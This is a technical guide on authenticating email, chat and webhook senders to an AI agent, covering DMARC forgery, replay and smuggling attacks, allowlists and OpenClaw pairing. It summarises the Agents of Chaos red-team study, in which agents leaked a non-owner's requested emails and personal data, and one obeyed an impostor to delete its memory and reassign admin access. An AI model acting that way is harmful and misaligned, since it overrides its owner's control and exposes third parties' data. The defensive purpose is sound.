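Authentication-Results: furniture.example;
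    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bounces.northwood.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=northwood.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=northwood.example
From: Northwood Accounts <accounts@northwood.example>
```

The first line names the organisation whose server ran the checks. SPF passed for the envelope domain, bounces.northwood.example, which is in relaxed alignment with the From domain. DKIM passed for northwood.example, which is the From domain itself. Either result alone would have been enough for DMARC to pass.

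A forger then writes in the supplier's name to say that its bank details have changed. The forger owns bulkmail.example and has set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly:

```
Authentication-Results: furniture.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bulkmail.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=bulkmail.example;
    dmarc=fail header.from=northwood.example
From: Northwood Accounts <accounts@northwood.example>
```

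The From line is the same as before, and both SPF and DKIM passed. Software that searched the header for "spf=pass" or "dkim=pass" would accept this message and give the forger the supplier's permissions. The forgery is visible only in the domains beside those results and in the DMARC result, which compares those domains with the From domain.

A less careful forger might put northwood.example on the envelope as well. SPF would then compare the forger's server with the supplier's list and, if the list ends in `-all`, report a fail. The forger also can't add a valid signature for northwood.example without the supplier's private key, so DMARC would fail again.

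### Which header to trust

Authentication-Results is ordinary text, and a sender can write one too. The forger could include this in the message before sending it:

```
Authentication-Results: furniture.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=northwood.example
```

If the agent's software reads the forged Authentication-Results header instead of the real one, it will treat the forged email as genuine. The header usually isn't signed, so its text can't show who added it. Under Kucherawy's solution, when a message arrives from outside, the company's mail server must delete any Authentication-Results header that already has the company's identifier, and then add its own. Programs that read the header later should use it only if it has that identifier.

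The mail server must delete forged headers, because a forger can copy the identifier that the software checks. The software must also accept only trusted identifiers, because otherwise a forger could run a server that reports whatever the forger wants. Kucherawy therefore recommends that programs ignore these headers until an administrator has confirmed that the mail server removes forgeries, and that the list of trusted servers start out empty.

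Servers add the header at the top of the message, so a genuine one should appear above the line where the company's server recorded receiving the message. Software should also ignore any results inside an attached email, because they describe an earlier delivery at best, and a mail server is unlikely to have removed forged ones there.

Ordinary code should read the results instead of the model. A forger can type a convincing Authentication-Results header into the body of an email, where no mail server will delete it, and a model that sees headers and body together might treat it as genuine. Code can take the result from the right header, choose the sender class and pass only that class to the agent.

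### Shahine's installation and AgentMail

Shahine's *Email Sender Authentication* documents a personal agent that takes requests by email. The developer, Omar Shahine, gives it a list of trusted people, their addresses and the domain that should sign each person's mail. About once a minute, the software looks for new messages. For each one, a script runs these checks before the agent sees anything:

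1. It reads the From address and looks it up in the list.
2. It reads the SPF and DKIM results that Apple's iCloud mail servers added.
3. It compares the DKIM signing domain with the one expected for that sender.

In the sample configuration, the agent handles a message normally only if SPF and DKIM both pass and the signing domain matches. If a check fails or the domain is wrong, the verdict is "suspicious", and the agent alerts its owner instead of acting on the message. The software quarantines mail from anyone who isn't on the list and mail for which it finds no trustworthy check results.

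Shahine's rules check for an expected signing domain, which serves much the same purpose as DMARC alignment, though the rules don't mention DMARC. The forged supplier email would fail this check because its signature came from bulkmail.example. The check also works for senders whose domains have no DMARC record. However, if a provider changes its signing domain, genuine mail will fail until Shahine updates the list. The script also accepts subdomains of the expected domain, so it has the same weakness as relaxed alignment.

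AgentMail provides inboxes for AI agents and has to accept mail from strangers. According to its *Why are my emails not showing up?*, the service drops a message that explicitly fails SPF or DKIM. It also drops one that fails DMARC, unless the sender's policy is `p=none`. If authentication headers are missing, AgentMail delivers the message with the label "unauthenticated", because some legitimate senders don't include them. Developers can subscribe to a separate notification for such mail.

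The table compares what each design's documented rules imply for mail that names a trusted sender in its From line.

| Message | Shahine | AgentMail |
|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM pass for the sender's domain | Agent handles it | Delivered |
| DKIM passes, SPF fails | Agent doesn't act, owner alerted | Dropped |
| No authentication headers | Quarantined | Delivered as unauthenticated |
| SPF and DKIM pass for a forger's domain; sender's policy is `p=reject` | Agent doesn't act, owner alerted | Dropped |
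| The same, but the sender's policy is `p=none` | Agent doesn't act, owner alerted | Delivered |

The last row is the most worrying, because the forged email about bank details could arrive without the warning label. If the timber supplier's policy is `p=none`, the email meets all of AgentMail's published conditions for authenticated mail, since neither SPF nor DKIM failed and the DMARC failure doesn't count under that policy. Many legitimate domains could be forged this way because, according to Herr and Levine, `p=none` is the usual starting point for owners who are still finding out which servers send their mail.

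AgentMail is also stricter than DMARC in one respect, since it drops mail that fails either SPF or DKIM, even if the other check passes with alignment. It sends no failure notice, and the sender's server may report that delivery succeeded. Staying silent avoids sending notices to people whose addresses a forger has used, but a genuine supplier with a faulty SPF record might wait days for an answer before anyone noticed the problem.

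Refusing mail without evidence suits Shahine, who expects requests from a few known people. The furniture company can't refuse every new customer, so it needs something closer to AgentMail's approach to delivery. It doesn't need AgentMail's approach to permissions. AgentMail looks mainly for signs of failure, whereas the office table should give a sender more access only when there is positive evidence. The company's software could turn each DMARC result into a sender class like this:

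| Result | Address on the company's list | Any other address |
|---|---|---|
| `pass` | Principal or verified approved partner | Verified stranger |
| `fail` | Known address that failed verification | Unverified stranger |
| `none` (no policy record) | As for `fail`, unless DKIM passed for the expected domain | Unverified stranger |
| `temperror` (temporary fault, such as a DNS server that doesn't answer) | Hold and check again, then as for `fail` | Hold and check again, then unverified stranger |
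| `permerror` (lasting fault, such as a malformed record) | As for `fail` | Unverified stranger |
| No trusted header | As for `fail` | Unverified stranger |

The exception for `none` comes from Shahine's rule and allows for small suppliers that sign their mail but have never published a DMARC record. Messages with several domains in the From line need a separate rule, because DMARC covers only messages with exactly one. Herr and Levine warn that attackers can add a second domain to avoid the check. The software can safely treat all such mail as unverified, since most of it is abusive or unwanted.

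### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass shows that the owner of the From domain authorised the message's use of that domain. Herr and Levine state that the check doesn't validate the part of the address before the @ sign, and that a pass implies nothing about the message's value or the domain owner's character. Archebelle-Smith writes that authentication confirms "domain identity, not intent". A forger who registers a domain that looks like the supplier's can get a pass for that domain.

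These checks rely on the domain's own mail service to control which person can send from each address. If northwood.example lets any employee send mail as accounts@northwood.example, all of their messages pass. Shahine's sample configuration trusts a partner's Gmail address when the signature comes from gmail.com. Because gmail.com signs mail for a huge number of people, the configuration relies on Google to stop one user from putting another's address in the From line. The SPF standard makes mail services responsible for preventing this, and suggests that anyone who needs to verify individuals use message cryptography such as PGP or S/MIME, in which people sign with their own keys.

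This matters most for the top row of the office table. A pass for furniture.example shows that a message came through the company's mail system, which the manager shares with every colleague who has an account. Her address therefore has to be on the list of principals, and the mail system has to prevent colleagues from sending from it. Even then, a message from an intruder in her account would pass, so the table requires approval for payments and deletions. For an ordinary request, the company can reasonably accept a pass as evidence that she made it.

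For the timber supplier, a pass can't supply human origination at all, because the supplier isn't a principal.

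## How unwanted mail passes authentication and genuine mail fails it

Mail that the timber supplier never wrote can pass DMARC, in which case the agent gives a stranger the supplier's permissions. The supplier's own mail can also fail, leaving a question about an invoice waiting until a person notices it. Rules that reduce one of these errors often increase the other, so the office manager needs to know what causes each and how to recognize it in the headers.

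### Hijacked accounts

Suppose an intruder steals the password of the supplier's bookkeeper and writes to the accounts agent from the bookkeeper's mailbox. The message leaves the supplier's servers with a valid signature, so it correctly passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The intruder can also read old correspondence and join an existing conversation about a real invoice.

This is one form of business email compromise, in which criminals use a business's email account, or an imitation of one, to divert payments. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), counted 24,768 such complaints in 2025. CyberScoop (2026) reports losses of almost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, mostly through wire transfers. Only investment fraud cost victims more, according to IC3. The complaint count doesn't separate hijacked accounts from forged senders or lookalike domains, and stricter authentication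 would stop only the forged senders.

An operator would see nothing unusual in the headers of a message from a hijacked account. Any warning signs are in the content, such as new bank details or a request unlike the supplier's earlier ones. The useful check is to confirm the request over a second channel, for instance by calling a phone number that the manager had before the message arrived. Replying to the email, or calling a number in it, would probably reach the intruder. The office table also limits the damage, since someone in the supplier's mailbox can get only the supplier's own records and payment dates.

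An intruder in the manager's mailbox is more dangerous. Her row of the table lets the agent read private files and write to other people without approval, so the intruder could ask it to send the price agreements to any address. The run would look exactly like one she had started, though no principal would have decided on it. The table requires approval for payments, but this helps only if the approval request goes somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as an app on the manager's phone. The company could ask for the same confirmation whenever a message in her name tells the agent to send private files to a new recipient.

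### Lookalike domains

Forgers can also register a lookalike domain and send mail from it that passes authentication. The domain may swap or add a letter, or use characters from another alphabet that look the same on screen.

In *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (2020), Shen, Wang and colleagues included lookalike characters in a test of 30 email services and 23 mail programs. They sent mail only to their own accounts and counted an attack on authentication as successful only if it worked three times. Ten services displayed lookalike addresses in a way that could fool a reader. At the time of the study, only Coremail, a Chinese provider, had fixed the problem, by putting spaces around the foreign characters.

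Ordinary code is better than people at spotting lookalike addresses. Two addresses that look identical on screen are different strings of characters, so software that compares the whole address with the company's list will treat the lookalike as a verified stranger. The agent can then send only the fixed acknowledgement. The risk returns when the agent drafts a fuller answer and the manager sends it herself because the sender's name looks familiar. A notice above the draft that the company has never received mail from this address would help, as would the usual phone call before anyone adds a supplier's "new" address to the list.

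### Mail programs that disagree about the sender

The programs that run the three checks are often separate from the one that displays the sender. If the From line is malformed or ambiguous, these programs may read different addresses in it. A server can then verify the forger's own domain while the recipient sees the supplier's.

In *Composition Kills* (2020), Chen, Paxson and Jiang studied the email standards and open-source mail software to find such disagreements, then tested what they found on 10 email providers and 19 mail programs. They identified 18 types of attack. At six of the providers, parts of the mail server interpreted the same message differently, so the server could record that forged mail had passed authentication. All ten were vulnerable to differences between how the server and the mail program interpreted a message. Shen and colleagues described 14 attacks, nine of them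 new, and every service and program they tested was vulnerable to at least one.

Providers have since closed many of these gaps. Gmail immediately fixed the flaws behind two of the attacks that Chen and colleagues reported, and Zoho changed its servers. Microsoft dismissed the report because the attacks relied on deceiving people. Shen and colleagues received positive responses from 11 providers, and Apple had fixed the problems in iCloud by the time their paper was published. Shen and colleagues also found that most flaws from an earlier study had disappeared within two years. The individual attacks are therefore mostly of historical interest, but their cause remains, because different developers still write the programs that have to agree.

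SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023) showed that sending and receiving servers could use different rules for where a message ends. The receiving server could therefore treat the end of one email as a second email, with a sender the attacker chose. Because the second email came from the provider's own server, SPF passed for the forged domain. The flaw at the German provider GMX and its parent Ionos exposed about 1.35 million domains to this forgery, and the one in Microsoft's Exchange Online exposed millions.

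GMX fixed its servers on 10 August 2023, and Microsoft had done so by 16 October. The developers of Postfix, a widely used mail server, released workarounds in December. Cisco considered its email gateway's behaviour a feature and declined to change the default setting. Around 40,000 domains were on its cloud service at the time, and any that used the default were open to smuggled mail. SEC Consult changed the setting on its own gateway. A company that uses this product should check its setting.

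The agent's software also reads the From line, and it can find a different domain than the mail server did. It should compare the domain it found with the `header.from` domain in the trusted Authentication-Results header, and treat any mismatch as a failed check. It should also fail any message with more than one From line. These checks wouldn't catch smuggled mail, where the domains match. But in one of SEC Consult's tests, the message passed DMARC on SPF alone and had no DKIM signature, so requiring a signature from the sender's domain would have stopped it.

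### Replayed messages

Requiring a signature doesn't stop a replay attack, in which someone who has received a signed message sends it again to other people. Chuang, Crocker and colleagues (2023), in *DKIM Replay Problem Statement*, note that DKIM signatures survive basic relaying between servers. This makes honest forwarding possible, but it also leaves a replayed message with a valid signature.

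In April 2025 an attacker replayed a message that Google had signed. EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* reports that the message passed DKIM and DMARC and reached a Gmail inbox. The Verge Today's *Google no reply dkim phishing scam* describes how it linked to a convincing support page on Google's own website-building service. Nick Johnson, a developer who received the message, told Google that the attackers were misusing its system for connecting outside applications to Google accounts. Google first answered that the system was "working as intended", then began work on a fix. Attackers had targeted PayPal's users in a similar way the month before.

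An attacker who replays mail can't normally change the signed text, but some signatures cover very little. Chen and colleagues found that American Airlines signed only the From header, so anyone replaying its mail could change the subject. Some domains also used an optional DKIM length limit to sign only the first part of the body, which let an attacker add text below it. One of the ten providers they tested, Zoho, sent mail with this limit. A domain owner can prevent some of these changes by signing more headers and leaving out the length limit.

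Even an unaltered replay can cause trouble for the accounts agent. Suppose the manager once emailed the agent, copying in somebody outside the company, to ask it to send a customer the current price list. If that person replays her message six months later, the agent may send the customer the new prices. The manager only decided to send the price list the first time, so the second email lacks human origination.

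When a message is replayed, an operator would see `dkim=pass` and `dmarc=pass`, often with an unrelated domain on the envelope, an old date or somebody else's address in the To line. The software can refuse messages that are more than a few days old and record each message's Message-ID header, a unique identifier, so that no message starts two runs. These checks are reliable only when the signature covers the date and Message-ID headers. Shahine's rule that SPF and DKIM must both pass wouldn't necessarily catch a replay, because the attacker can get an SPF pass for a domain of their own. The rule would also need to require that the SPF pass be for the domain in the From line.

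### Forwarding services that lend their reputation

SPF was easier to rely on when most organisations ran their own mail servers. Today, many domains share the servers of a few large providers. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept any. A domain that also sends through such a provider normally authorises the provider's servers in its SPF record and relies on the provider to stop other customers from using the domain's name.

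Forwarding could get around that protection. A provider might stop its customers from writing mail in another organisation's name, yet forward a forged message from outside, which then left from servers that the forged domain had authorised. For *Forward Pass* (2023), Liu, Akiwate and colleagues set up accounts at 16 email providers and four mailing-list services, and sent genuine and forged messages through every combination of forwarder and recipient. Ten of the providers let customers forward mail to any address without the recipient's agreement.

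One attack worked through six providers, including Outlook and iCloud, even when the forged domain had a `p=reject` policy. It exposed 32% of US government domains and more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains. In tests, a message spoofing the US State Department's domain reached a Gmail inbox without a warning.

By the time the study appeared, Gmail and Hushmail had fixed the problems it reported, and Microsoft had begun to reject forged mail from domains with `p=reject`. Apple's fix for iCloud was also partial, since it left out domains with `p=none`. Mail2World remained vulnerable, and Runbox didn't consider the reported behaviour a vulnerability.

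Mailing lists could also help forged messages pass authentication. If an organisation ran a list under its own domain and had a `p=none` policy, the list might accept a message forged in a colleague's name and resend it from the organisation's servers, and the resent message would pass. Liu and colleagues estimated that this affected roughly 10% of .edu domains and 5% of .gov domains. They did the study partly because a phishing message had spread this way at their own university.

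The furniture company should check whether its accounts address is a group address, because a group address can work like a mailing list. A request forged in the manager's name might fail DMARC when it reaches the group but pass when the group forwards it to the agent. Connecting the agent to a mailbox that receives outside mail directly avoids this, and a `p=reject` policy on the company's own domain reduces the risk.

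Forged mail that gains a pass through forwarding often has an SPF pass for the right domain but no matching DKIM signature, so requiring one also helps against this kind of forgery. The requirement can fail when the forwarding service adds its own signature without proper checks, which Shen and colleagues found at Alibaba Cloud, Office 365 and Yahoo. Liu and colleagues found a variant of this fault at iCloud, Hushmail and Runbox.

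### Weak and missing domain policies

Most forgeries need none of these techniques, because so many domains have no DMARC policy or one that asks for no action. The figures depend heavily on which domains the researchers count:

| Sample | Publish a DMARC record | Ask servers to quarantine or reject failures |
|---|---|---|
| Top million domains, July 2026 (Berezin) | 45.8% | 21.5% |
| Top 1.8 million domains, early 2026 (EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026)) | 52.1% | 22.9% |
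| 73.3 million domains (Red Sift, cited by DMARCguard (2026)) | 14.9% | 2.5% (reject only) |

The share of domains with a DMARC record has grown quickly since 2023, when EasyDMARC put it at 29.1%. Google and Yahoo began requiring a record from bulk senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025, but all three accept `p=none`. Berezin found that the most common record contains only a version number and `p=none`, and that 58,064 domains publish it. Among domains with a record, the share that enforce it fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July count.

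The findings of Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) in *From Matrix to Metrics* seem more hopeful. They scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day for eight months and found that domains were moving towards stronger settings. Both findings can be true, because existing owners may tighten their policies while newcomers publish starter records. The samples also differ, and larger organisations probably have more staff to maintain their settings.

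Software that reads the DMARC result can still detect a failure when the policy is `p=none`. A missing record is harder to deal with, because `dmarc=none` gives the operator no pass or fail to act on. The timber supplier is more likely to resemble the domains in the last row of the table than those in the first two, although many of those 73.3 million domains may not send mail. The manager should therefore expect several suppliers to have no record. If those suppliers sign their mail, the software can check for the expected signing domain, which she should confirm by phone. A person should handle messages from suppliers that have no record and don't sign their mail.

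### Genuine mail that fails

Many owners keep `p=none` because they fear losing genuine mail, which can happen when mail is forwarded. Suppose the furniture company changed its name and still forwards mail from its old address. When the supplier writes to that address, the forwarding server sends the message on from its own network address, which isn't in the supplier's SPF record. If the forwarder keeps the supplier's domain on the envelope, SPF fails. If it substitutes its own domain, SPF can pass, but for a domain that doesn't match the From line. In both cases DMARC depends entirely on the DKIM signature.

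The signature survives if the forwarder doesn't change the signed parts of the message. Mailing lists often do change them, by adding an unsubscribe footer or a label in the subject line. Mail that a supplier sends through a trade association's list can therefore fail both checks. Some lists avoid this by putting their own address in the From line. Their mail then passes DMARC for the list's domain, but the agent's software no longer has a verified address for the person who wrote it.

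Mistakes by domain owners also cause failures. Länge and colleagues warn that faulty SPF or DKIM settings can make genuine mail fail while an owner is introducing DMARC. They recommend moving to `p=reject` only after using reports of failures to find and fix the problems. Because the agent's software has to handle mail from suppliers who haven't done this, it will sometimes have to treat an honest supplier as a known address that failed verification.

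An operator would see `dmarc=fail`, perhaps with a header that names a mailing list or a record of an extra server along the route. A forger can also add such headers, so they shouldn't restore any permissions, but they are useful for finding the cause. If the cause is the company's own forwarding, the agent can collect mail directly from the old mailbox. If a supplier's settings are wrong, somebody has to phone the supplier, who may not know that its mail is failing.

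ARC, the Authenticated Received Chain, is an experimental standard for forwarded mail. Each forwarder records its SPF, DKIM and DMARC results and signs the record. The final server can then accept a message that passed authentication before forwarding but fails afterwards. But the server has to trust the forwarder, because a dishonest or faulty one can record a pass that never happened.

Early versions of ARC had serious faults. Shen and colleagues found it at only three of the 30 services they studied, and two of those, Office 365 and Zoho, passed on incorrect results. Liu and colleagues showed that Zoho's fault let forged mail from any domain reach its users. Zoho has since fixed it. Archebelle-Smith writes that work is under way to redesign DKIM using lessons from ARC, so that mail systems can track changes to a message and who made them. Until the new DKIM is available, the company should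 accept ARC results only from forwarders it knows, such as the service that handles its old address.

The company doesn't have to choose between accepting every DMARC pass and demanding that both checks succeed. Its software can look at which check passed for the sender's own domain and adjust the permissions:

| Passes for the sender's domain | Honest explanation | Abuse that can look the same | Treatment |
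|---|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM | Mail sent directly | Hijacked account | Normal permissions for the class |
| DKIM only | Forwarded mail | Replayed message | Normal permissions if the date, recipient and Message-ID are in order |
| SPF only | Sender who doesn't sign mail | Smuggled mail, or a forgery sent through a forwarder | A person approves every reply |
| Neither | Mailing list or faulty settings | Ordinary forgery | Known address that failed verification |

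Suppliers need this flexibility because the manager can't control how they send mail. The agent can require both checks for her own messages, because the company runs the domain and can make sure that her mail is signed and reaches the agent without forwarding. If one of her messages still fails, she can repeat the request in person, which takes a few minutes.

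## Identifying chat and webhook senders and keeping an allowlist

Suppose the furniture company's agent also takes invoice questions from the timber supplier's bookkeeper on Telegram and customer orders through a form on the company's website. SPF, DKIM and DMARC cover only email, so the office manager needs other evidence of who is writing. For a chat message, that evidence is the account number the platform attaches to it, and for a web request, it is usually a signature.

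### Account numbers and display names

Telegram gives every account a permanent number, such as 123456789. The account's holder can also register a username, such as @alice, and choose a display name. An allowlist should contain the number, because the holder can change the other two.

Developers often write allowlists that match names a sender can change. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that thirteen security advisories (published notices of flaws) in an early batch for OpenClaw concerned this mistake. In OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, an operator who listed "alice" to allow the account with that permanent ID also let in anyone who changed their display name to "alice".

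The Telegram version of this flaw could admit the wrong person without deliberate impersonation. If the real Alice gave up her username, whoever registered it next would get her access. OpenClaw's tests had treated matching by username as correct, and the developers had to reverse one of them when they fixed the flaw. They also released a tool that looks up each listed username and replaces it with an account number. The tool presumably finds whoever holds the username now, so an operator should still check with each person that the number is theirs.

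| Channel | Put on the list | Leave off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | Username, display name |
| Discord | User ID | Display name |
| Nextcloud Talk | `actor.id` | `actor.name` |
| Google Chat | Resource name, `users/<id>` | Email address |

An account number shows which account sent a message, but not who was using it. If an intruder takes over the bookkeeper's Telegram account, the intruder's messages will carry the right account number, just as email sent from a compromised mailbox passes DMARC.

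### Signatures on webhook requests

A webhook is a web request that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a new order. The receiving service has a web address, and anyone who can reach it can send a request there with any content they like. A signature lets the receiver tell genuine requests from forged ones. A common method, HMAC-SHA256, relies on a secret k that the two services share in advance:

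1. The sending service computes a tag t = HMAC-SHA256(k, m), where m is the content of the request, and sends t along with m.
2. The receiving service computes the tag again from its own copy of k and the content it received.
3. If the two tags match, the software accepts the request. Otherwise it refuses the request before the agent sees any of it.

Nobody without k can feasibly produce the right tag, and changing a single character of m changes the tag. If m includes the sending time, the receiver can also refuse old requests that someone has copied and resent. Telegram uses a simpler check, a fixed secret token in a header. This shows that the sender knows the token, but the token doesn't depend on the request's content.

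An allowlist of chat accounts can depend on this check, because the sender's account number may arrive inside a webhook request. According to GitLab's advisory database, some operators ran OpenClaw's Telegram connection through a webhook without setting the secret. An attacker who could reach the webhook's address could then put any account number in a forged message, and the allowlist would accept the message if that number was listed.

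Ten of the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined concerned missing or ineffective webhook checks. Often the agent's software exempted requests from its own machine. Many installations run a proxy, a program that relays outside requests, on that same machine, so a stranger's request appeared to come from the machine itself. The fixes removed the exemption so that the software checked every request.

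Sample code can also mislead. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, includes a webhook receiver that checks senders by reading a header called X-Sender. The sender fills in that header and can put any name in it. This is adequate for testing on the developer's own computer, but a receiver with a public address needs to check a signature.

A valid signature identifies only the service that sent the request. When a customer fills in the furniture company's order form, the website signs the request, but the customer wrote the text. The agent's software should therefore give the run the permissions of that customer's sender class, and treat a first-time customer as a stranger.

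### Checking the person and not the chat room

Claude Code can receive chat messages through channels, which are plugins that pass outside events into a running session. Anthropic advises channel developers to check the sender's identity rather than the room's. Its Telegram example compares `message.from.id`, not `message.chat.id`, with the allowlist. Checking the room would let anyone in an allowlisted group send messages to the agent.

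For example, the manager might create a group with the supplier's bookkeeper and a delivery driver, and add it to the allowlist. If the driver later adds a colleague, the colleague can start runs too, although nobody at the furniture company decided to allow it. The software would also have no basis for giving the manager more permissions than the driver.

Some agent systems do not preserve the sender's identity as they process a message. Of the four systems that Siu and colleagues audited, NemoClaw has an allowlist of chats. SecLawAI tells the model only a chat number and a first name, which nobody has checked and several people may share. In IronClaw, every user has a permanent identifier, but the software drops it before the model sees the message.

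OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* is less strict, treating it as normal for any member of a private room of trusted family, friends or teammates to trigger the agent. It recommends sender lists for rooms where strangers can join or post. This is reasonable for a family whose members would all get the same permissions. The furniture company gives different people different permissions, so it needs the sender's account number even in a room where it trusts everyone.

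### The Agents of Chaos study

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when agents rely on their own judgement about who is speaking. The study used agents running on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to Discord, a chat platform. It could run any shell command on its machine, with no restrictions on its tools. Each agent's instructions named its owner, but other people could also write to it. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers accepted an invitation to try to make the agents misbehave. The study reports eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the attack failed.

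In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash blamed it for a breach of privacy and told it that time was running out. He then asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash gave him a file of 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, with senders' addresses and subject lines. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash gave him nine emails unrelated to him.

A second case tested whether an agent would protect private data that nobody had marked as secret. The researchers planted a fictional owner's social security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails. The agent, Jarvis, refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number, but when asked for the whole email, it handed over everything, including the number. Jarvis seems to have reacted to the sensitive words in the first request rather than to who was asking. A rule barring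 this person from reading the owner's mail would have stopped both requests.

In the impersonation case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and asked for privileged actions in a channel where Ash had already refused. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and reassign administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same method to make Ash email a false accusation to its entire mailing list.

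Discord user IDs stay the same across channels, so the ID that exposed the impostor in the first channel was also available in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions. This would help, but the model could still fail to compare the two IDs. Code that compared them before every run would produce the same result in both channels.

Agents running the same model also disagreed. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved the file. The two later discussed the request on Discord and agreed on a more cautious policy.

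Another researcher, posing as Doug and Mira's owner, Andy, emailed them to say that an impostor controlled Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account whether it was really Andy. If the story had been true, the impostor would also have said yes. Here too, the manager should confirm by phone.

Case studies like these can't show how often agents fail. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that the failures exist, which takes only one example, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one found a method that worked. An agent that gave 124 records to one stranger might have refused the next hundred strangers. The study also had no comparison group of agents with allowlists or restricted tools, so it can't show how much those controls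 would have helped. The software was at an early stage and the researchers had trouble setting it up, so newer models and products with more safeguards may do better.

### OpenClaw's admission policies and pairing

OpenClaw does have controls that act before the model sees a message. For direct messages, an operator chooses one of four policies:

| Policy | What happens when an unknown sender writes |
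|---|---|
| `pairing` (the default) | OpenClaw sends back a code and withholds the message from the agent until the operator approves the sender |
| `allowlist` | OpenClaw blocks the message and sends no code |
| `open` | The agent receives the message, provided the operator has put "*", meaning everyone, on the list |
| `disabled` | OpenClaw ignores all direct messages, including those from known senders |

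Groups have separate settings, which control both the groups OpenClaw accepts and the members who may trigger the agent in them.

Pairing lets an operator add people to the list without having to look up their account numbers. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes the procedure, which for the timber supplier would go like this:

1. The bookkeeper sends the agent a message on Telegram. OpenClaw replies with an eight-character code, which is valid for one hour.
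2. The manager opens the list of pending requests, which includes the account ID of each sender.
3. She approves the request or dismisses it. A dismissed sender can ask again later.
4. If she approves, OpenClaw stores the account ID, and the bookkeeper's later messages reach the agent.

The manager can't tell from the procedure who owns the account. If she approves a request because the sender's name is "Northwood Accounts", she repeats Ash's mistake, since anyone can choose that name. She should phone the bookkeeper on a number she already has and ask for the code. If it matches, she knows the bookkeeper can read messages sent to that account.

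OpenClaw allows only three pending requests for each of the operator's channel accounts, and ignores new ones until one expires or the operator approves one. This prevents strangers from filling the manager's screen with requests, but three of their requests could keep the bookkeeper waiting. An office with a few regular contacts could use pairing while it adds them and then switch to `allowlist`. For Claude Code's Telegram channel, Anthropic similarly recommends that users pair their own account and then close the channel to everyone else. Claude Code's approved channel plugins silently drop messages from anyone who isn't on the list.

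Approving a sender approves the person, not any request they make later, so the bookkeeper gets only the permissions in the partner row of the office table.

### Permission to talk and permission to command

A chat agent usually accepts commands that control the agent itself, as well as questions. In OpenClaw, a command owner can update the software, restart it, change its configuration and approve its shell commands. Approving a sender through pairing normally allows that person only to send direct messages.

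The one exception is that if no command owner exists yet and the operator approves a request by typing a command in the terminal, OpenClaw automatically makes that sender the owner. The rule is meant to help people who pair their own phone first. But if the manager first approves the timber supplier's bookkeeper, the bookkeeper gets control of the agent. In OpenClaw's web interface, the operator has to select ownership as a separate option. The manager can avoid the problem by making herself the owner before she approves anyone.

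GitLab reports that an earlier flaw in OpenClaw's Slack connection let anyone run privileged commands if the operator had let anyone send direct messages. Under OpenClaw's current rules, unless the operator writes a separate list for commands, permission to use them follows the channel's allowlist, and an empty allowlist leaves commands "effectively open". The furniture company should therefore write the separate list, with only the manager on it.

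Claude Code combines the two permissions in another way. If a channel forwards approval requests, anyone on its sender list can answer them (see the section on approving consequential actions).

### A separate session for each sender

A session is the conversation history that the model receives along with a new message. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, so that an owner can begin a conversation on one device and continue it on another. This becomes dangerous once a second person can write to the agent. The bookkeeper could ask what the agent discussed earlier, and the model would have access to the manager's messages. The bookkeeper's messages would also remain in the session when the manager next wrote, and an instruction hidden in them could take effect in a run with the manager's permissions.

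Setting `dmScope` to `per-channel-peer` gives each sender on each channel a separate session. OpenClaw's security audit recommends this when it detects several people writing. The setting separates conversations but not files or control of the machine, so OpenClaw advises running separate installations for people who might attack one another. Operators can also link one person's accounts on different platforms so that they share a session. Operators should verify both accounts first, because otherwise an impostor could join somebody else's conversation.

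The impersonation of Ash's owner illustrates a drawback of separate sessions. Ash had become suspicious in the first channel, but none of that history carried over to the second. If the manager or the agent decides that an account is hostile, the software should add it to a blocklist that applies to every session.

### Lists that admitted the wrong people

An allowlist can be correct and still fail because of a flaw in the code that reads it. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a flaw in BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that connects OpenClaw to iMessage. If the list of permitted senders was empty, the `pairing` and `allowlist` policies had no effect, and strangers could message the agent. The flaw has a severity score of 6.3 out of 10, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.22.

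The agent should accept a sender only if the sender is on the allowlist, so an empty list should block everyone. Programmers can easily assume instead that an empty list means nobody has set a restriction. This mistake is particularly unfortunate with pairing, because an operator who is about to approve the first sender would naturally start with an empty list. The optional Twitch plugin had a related fault. If the setting for permitted roles was empty, any Twitch user who could mention the agent could reach it, regardless of the list of user IDs.

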